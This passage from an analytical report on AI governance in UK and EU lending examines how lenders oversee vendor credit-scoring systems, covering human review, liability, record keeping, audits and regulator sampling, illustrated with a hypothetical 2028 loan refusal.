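Firms knew much less about the systems they bought than about those they built. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed systems and 24% claimed it of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The firms were describing themselves to their own regulators, so these figures are probably too favourable, if anything. The 81% also covers very different practices. It could include a bank that sends its vendor forty questions and disputes the answers, as well as one that just files the certificate and renews the contract.

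Checks after purchase seem to be less common than the policies that require them. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. These figures cover AI in general, so they do not show that firms neglect bought-in systems in particular. But a firm that does not monitor a vendor's system is less likely to notice if the vendor replaces the model inside it.

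The firms seem to know that they have a problem overseeing vendors' AI. When asked what they found difficult about governance, 54% chose applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, the FCA has also called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks.

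Relying on a vendor's assurances can still be reasonable. A lender with four credit officers cannot take apart a scoring model, and the vendor may refuse to let it try. But this reliance makes sense only if someone competent has inspected the model, and for much of the AI that banks buy it is unclear who that would be. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants' view that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. A common standard would at least let a small lender benefit from questions that a large bank had thought to ask.

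The UK's new regime for critical third parties covers vendors' resilience, so it does not fill the gap left by vendor certificates. The Treasury has designated four companies under it, which belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. Their resilience matters because an outage at one of them could stop thousands of firms from working. But a loan officer may still have no way to question a credit-scoring system that runs without interruption on a well-supervised cloud.

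### Who answers when nobody really reviewed the decision

Suppose that in March 2028 the scoring system misreads an applicant's payslip and recommends refusing the loan, and an officer confirms the refusal after nine seconds. When the applicant complains, the lender truthfully replies that it used a system with a CE marking and a declaration of conformity. The vendor replies, also truthfully, that it had instructed the lender to check payslips and to give each reviewer no more than 40 files a day.

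Each company had also counted on the other. The vendor might have accepted an error rate of 5% because its risk assessment assumed that reviewers would catch four errors in five, leaving only 1% of decisions wrong. The lender saw the 1% figure in the vendor's documents and concluded that nine seconds per review was plenty. At 12,000 recommendations a month, the vendor expected 120 wrong decisions. If hurried officers catch only 2% of the 600 wrong recommendations, 588 get through. The vendor's assessment relies on a human review that the lender treats as a formality, and nobody has compared the assessment with the lender's practice.

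The certificate does little to help the lender with the regulator, because the lender itself must follow the instructions and make sure that the review is meaningful. The applicant can also ask the lender for an explanation. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* describes the right of people affected by certain high-risk decisions to learn the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A declaration of conformity does not contain either piece of information.

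The vendor's reply is better, but it has limits. Its instructions do not fix a product that people cannot effectively oversee, for example because the payslip opens only after five clicks. The AI Act also requires the vendor to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to keep collecting data on how its system performs after sale. A vendor that runs the system in the cloud and sees reviewers at 200 of its 300 customers closing files within seconds can hardly keep assuming that they catch four errors in five. Its risk assessment is then out of date, and it has reason to redesign the screen or warn its customers. The vendor and the customer face the same maximum fine for breaching their duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

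Article 82 of the GDPR requires a controller, here the lender, to compensate people for damage caused by unlawful processing unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A vendor that processes data on the lender's behalf is liable only if it breached its own duties as a processor or departed from the lender's lawful instructions. Where both are responsible, the applicant can claim the full amount from either, and whichever company pays can recover the other's share. The lender would probably be easier to claim from, since the applicant may never have heard of the vendor.

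The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exposes vendors to more liability in other fields. It covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because a defective ward system failed to raise the alarm could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive compensates for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination, so the refused borrower would need to rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law or national liability rules.

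The lender could still sue the vendor under their contract if the system was worse than promised. But it would have to explain why it gave its officers 150 files a day when the instructions specified 40, and a court might well reduce or refuse damages.

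## What internal records fail to cover, and what outside checks add

The lender's own records are much better evidence of what its officers did in March than anything the vendor can supply. But the lender is the company under investigation, and it decides what to write down, what to keep and which files to hand over. Even records kept honestly can fail to show a fault in the scoring model, or make a junior officer look responsible for a manager's decision.

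### Records that the lender writes and selects

Suppose a supervisor asks for 50 review records from March and lets the lender pick them. If officers skimped on 3,600 of the 12,000 reviews, the lender can still pick 50 genuine records of careful work from the other 8,400. A supervisor who drew the 50 at random would expect to find about 15 poor reviews.

Officers also write some records late. An officer who decides 150 files during the day and types all the reasons between 17:00 and 17:30 has 12 seconds for each, and some of the reasons will be guesses at what the officer thought that morning. An independent timestamp can show when somebody wrote a note, but not whether the note gives the real reason. Late notes can be honest, such as after a computer failure, so the lender should record the time of the decision and the time of the note separately. A note written after the applicant complained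 deserves much less weight, because by then the officer knew which point was in dispute.

The design of the form also affects what goes into the record. DLA Piper warns that a reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify the decision more fully than one who agrees. If the lender's software requires a paragraph to override the system but only a click to agree, a tired officer will have a reason to agree to avoid the extra writing.

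### Logs on the vendor's servers

If the vendor runs the scoring system in the cloud, the event log is on the vendor's computers. Until a complaint arrives, the lender may not discover that the vendor deleted the log after six months, or that it gives its customers only a monthly summary. The log may also disappear if the vendor goes out of business.

The vendor also has its own interests. If the payslip viewer failed for two hours on 12 March, the log would help explain why officers opened no payslips, but it would embarrass the vendor.

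A log held by somebody other than the lender is still useful, because the lender's staff cannot edit it. The best arrangement is probably for the vendor to keep the original and send the lender a copy every day. If either company later changed an entry, the other could show the difference.

### Faults that no reviewer could see

Suppose the scoring model gives part-time workers 12 points too few. With a cut-off of 560, it recommends refusing part-timers who should have scored between 560 and 571. If there are 240 such applicants a month, each of the four officers sees 60 of them, or three a day among 150 files.

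A conscientious officer opens the payslips, finds that they match the stated income and confirms the refusal. The record is complete and accurate, but 240 people a month are still refused a loan because of the fault. Planted errors would not reveal it either, since the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

Comparing many borrowers would reveal the fault. If part-timers who scored 565 default on 2% of their loans and full-timers with the same score default on 4%, the model probably overestimates the risk of lending to part-timers. A small lender might wait years for enough defaults to be sure, but the vendor, with pooled data from 300 customers, could find out much sooner.

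### Duties to keep records and duties to delete them

A review record contains personal data about the officer as well as the applicant. A manager could reconstruct most of an officer's working day from opening and closing times recorded to the second for 3,000 files a month. The GDPR requires the lender to tell officers what it records and why, and to collect no more than it needs. If the lender collected the times to prove oversight, it would need a separate legal justification to use them to choose whom to make redundant.

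Applicants may also want their data deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, with exceptions including data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The lender can therefore probably refuse to delete a review record while the applicant could still sue over the decision. Keeping copies of the payslips for ten years would be harder to justify.

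The lender can reduce the conflict by treating the data differently according to their use. It might keep the reasons and times for each case until the deadline for complaints has passed, but replace officers' names with codes and let only two people see the list that matches the codes to the names. It could delete more detailed data, such as mouse clicks, once it has calculated the monthly statistics.

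Coded records are still personal data, because someone can match the codes to the names. Once the lender has deleted the detailed data, nobody can check the statistics. An outsider could check them before then, which is one reason to have an examination every year instead of waiting for a complaint.

### How the blame can fall on the reviewer

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The term compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility and the technological system is protected.

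One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

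Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information.

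Something similar could happen at the lender after a wrong refusal. The review record identifies credit officer 3 and shows that the officer did not open the payslips. It probably does not identify the manager who set the target of 150 files a day, or the designer at the vendor who hid the payslips behind five clicks. More detailed records could make this worse, because they make the officer's mistake easier to prove while the manager's decision remains in an old email.

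Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies then allow agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. In one case Green discusses, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software picked out the wrong face. Officers should have checked the match properly, but blaming only them leaves out the officials who chose to use the software and the company that sold it.

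Green has since repeated the point about time, telling the *Financial Times* that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" and have many cases, as quoted by the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2025). The idea that a human reviewer preserves accountability is still popular with American policymakers. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls it the default answer in current proposals for government AI and argues that it needs much closer scrutiny.

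Some reviewers do deserve blame, such as an officer who never opened the payslips when three others with the same workload usually did. To judge an officer fairly, an investigator needs to know how many files the officer had that day, who set the target and whether the officer had objected to it. An email from officer 3 in February saying that 150 files were too many could be one of the most important documents in the case. The lender has little incentive to file it with the review records, so a regulator should ask for it specifically.

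Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and present empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A private lender's board could require a trial, in which officers check files containing planted errors, before it approves the system. If officers caught 70% of the errors at 40 files a day and 20% at 150, the directors would have to choose a workload knowing those figures. If they chose 150, the minutes would show who had accepted the lower rate. A trial would delay the launch and couldn't show what happened later, for instance after two officers had left.

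### Senior managers who answer for the system

Some financial regulators also place less weight on the individual reviewer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. The FSB coordinates financial regulators in the major economies.

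In June the FSB consulted on twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The first four cover governance of the whole organisation and emphasise the "pivotal role" of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains that the practices are nonbinding and come largely from what leading banks and insurers already do.

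The UK's Senior Managers Regime, the rules behind financial firms' statements of responsibilities, is a binding version of this idea. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, suggests that personal accountability could stop firms from treating fines as just another business cost. A head of lending who is personally responsible for the review process has good reason to ask whether three minutes per file is enough.

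Mills expects the regime to work well when AI assists people or recommends decisions to them. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares an action and a person only authorises it. When AI acts alone and people only monitor the results, firms may struggle to produce evidence of "meaningful human control". Officially, the lender's officers decide and the system only recommends. If the officers spend nine seconds on most files, they may in practice be authorising decisions the system has made, and the head of lending needs to know that.

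To hold a senior manager responsible for a firm's breach under the regime, the FCA has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, but the GDPR's accountability principle requires the lender to show that it complied. Missing review records could therefore damage the lender's case before the data protection authority and make the FCA's case against the head of lending harder to prove.

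Holding senior managers accountable works well against scapegoating, because it makes the person who set the workload answerable. It also suits systems that take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. But it does not show a refused applicant whether anybody read the application, which is what matters under Article 22 of the GDPR. The head of lending also depends on records kept at lower levels. Without figures on workload and missed errors, it would be hard to know which steps were reasonable, and firms have told Mills they want clearer guidance on this.

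### Contract rights

The lender can fill some gaps in its records through its contract with the vendor. DLA Piper recommends that vendors supply logs, alerts and information about changes, and that contracts with regulated customers support audits and cooperation with supervisors. It also suggests questions to settle in advance, such as whether the customer could reconstruct how the system reached a decision, and who can pause the system and how quickly.

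For the lender, the most useful terms would probably be:

- a daily copy of the event log, in a format that the lender can read without the vendor's software;
- storage of the original log for as long as applicants can complain, even if the contract ends earlier;
- 30 days' notice of any new version of the model;
- a right to have an auditor examine the vendor's logs and its process for making changes.

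The notice period gives the lender time to run, say, 200 old applications through the new version and compare its recommendations with the previous version's. If 14 changed, officers could review those files and decide whether the changes made sense before the new model scored any real applicants.

These rights address custody of the logs and unannounced changes. They take staff time and storage, and the vendor may charge more. A small lender may not get them, since a vendor with 300 customers won't want 300 different contracts or 300 visiting auditors. The customers could share one auditor.

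Industry templates can also help. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from a deputy governor of the Bank of England to Parliament's Treasury Committee, mentions a published model for dividing responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. The model covers security risks, so the lender would still need its own terms for logs of human review.

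A contract with the vendor cannot show that an officer read an application. A right to audit is also of little use if the lender never exercises it, and a supervisor could reasonably ask when the lender last did.

### An outside examination of the lender's own controls

The accountants who wrote the SOC 2 report examined the vendor, but the lender could pay an accounting firm to examine the lender's review process in a similar way. The firm would test whether the lender's controls worked. For example, it could check whether an officer recorded a decision before each refusal letter went out, and whether the officer opened the payslips when the refusal was for low income.

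The international standard ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance for such work. For reasonable assurance, accountants gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they word their conclusion positively, as in "the controls operated effectively in March". For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk and word their conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the controls did not operate effectively".

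In a limited examination of the lender, the accountants might interview the head of lending and two officers, look at the monthly statistics and ask about anything odd, such as a median review time of nine seconds. For reasonable assurance, they might draw 60 refusals at random, compare the review records with the vendor's log, check that the number of letters matches the number of decisions and sit next to officers while they work.

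The size of the sample makes a large difference. If officers had left the payslips closed in 10% of the relevant cases, a random sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one such case, while a sample of five would have a 59% chance of including none. A reader who skips to the conclusion could easily miss this difference, because "nothing has come to our attention" sounds reassuring even when the accountants checked very few files.

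An outside examination reduces the problems of selection and late notes, because the accountants choose the files and can compare them with a log that the lender did not write. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, describes a gap between what organisations attest to and what outside assessors observe. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a gap, but the Uber and Cigna cases suggest that such gaps can exist.

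Reasonable assurance costs more than limited assurance because it takes more work, and a lender with two employees might not be able to afford either. The lender also pays the examiner, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a vendor pays one.

Someone also has to choose the criteria. If the lender's stated control is that "an officer opens every file", the accountants could find that it operated effectively even though the officers closed most files after nine seconds. A regulator would learn much more from a control such as "officers catch at least 60% of planted errors". The lender could take topics from the ICO's toolkit or the EDPS's checklist, but it would have to set most of the pass marks itself and explain them. The accountants would not find the 12 missing points for part-time workers unless they also tested the model.

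### Regulators who decide a sample of cases again

A regulator could also draw some of the lender's cases at random and have its own examiners decide them again from the original documents. The lender would not choose the cases or pay the examiners directly. At ten minutes a case, 100 cases would take about 17 hours. Doing this once a year at 300 lenders would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time examiners.

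If the examiners found no inadequate review among the 100, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 3%, which could still mean up to about 350 inadequate reviews in March. The sample would be weaker evidence of whether officers catch errors. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, it would contain only about five wrong ones, far too few to distinguish a good team from a mediocre one. The regulator would need a larger sample or the results of a test with planted errors.

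State auditors who rechecked compliance with New York City's hiring law found many potential problems that the city had missed, which suggests that a second check is worthwhile. But they were looking for missing audits and notices, which are much easier to recognise than a careless loan review. Two experienced credit officers may disagree about a borderline application without either being careless, so examiners should look for facts that the first officer missed and give less weight to differences of judgement.

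A regulator's examiners also depend on what the lender kept, including the copy of the screen, and they usually arrive after the harm has occurred. Like the lender's officers, they would miss a model fault that shows up only across thousands of borrowers.

Regulators therefore need some ability to test models as well. Mills says the FCA may need to evaluate them independently rather than rely solely on assessments by firms or their suppliers, though without becoming a certifier of models. Breeden says the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. Its supervisors can already ask banks how they validate and monitor their models, which takes far fewer resources than repeating that work.

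### The lender's evidence file

Suppose the supervisor asks about March 2028, when the AI Act's rules for credit scoring will apply. The table shows a file that a well-prepared lender could put together and the claim each item supports.

| Item | Source | Claim it supports | What the supervisor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Vendor | People can oversee the system | Who carried out the assessment, and whether the lender followed the instructions |
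| Notices of new versions | Vendor | People can oversee the system, in the version the lender used | Whether the version and settings match those the vendor assessed |
| Appointments, training and lending limits | Lender | The lender assigned capable people | Whether they were in force in March |
| Daily workload, targets and officers' objections | Lender | The lender assigned capable people and supported them | Who set the targets, and what happened after an objection |
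| Review records | Lender | A person reviewed this decision | When the officer wrote the reasons, and what was on the screen |
| Event log | Vendor's original and lender's copy | A person reviewed this decision | Whether the two copies agree with each other and with the review record |
| Number of decision letters sent | Outside printing company | A person reviewed every decision, with none missing | Whether it equals the number of review records |
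| Planted errors and second decisions on a random sample | Lender, with an outsider choosing the cases | The review could catch errors | How hard the planted errors were, and whether the results fit the override rate |
| Assurance report on the lender's controls | Accounting firm | Capable people and actual reviews; ability to catch errors only if the firm tested it | Limited or reasonable assurance, the period covered and the criteria |

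A supervisor investigating one complaint would start with the review record, the log and the version notice for that application. The other items help the supervisor judge how much to trust those three. For example, a review record that reads "payslips match stated income" is easier to believe if the reviewer who wrote it usually catches false incomes.

The lender should also keep unfavourable results in the file. If it tests its officers every month but shows the supervisor only the best three months, it has selected its evidence, just as if it had picked the 50 best review records.

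A lender with two employees and 200 applications a month does not need all of this. It could keep the vendor's papers, write a sentence explaining each decision and store a copy of the log. Once a month, each employee could pick ten of the other's cases at random and decide them again without seeing the first decision. At ten minutes a case, this would take three hours and twenty minutes in total.
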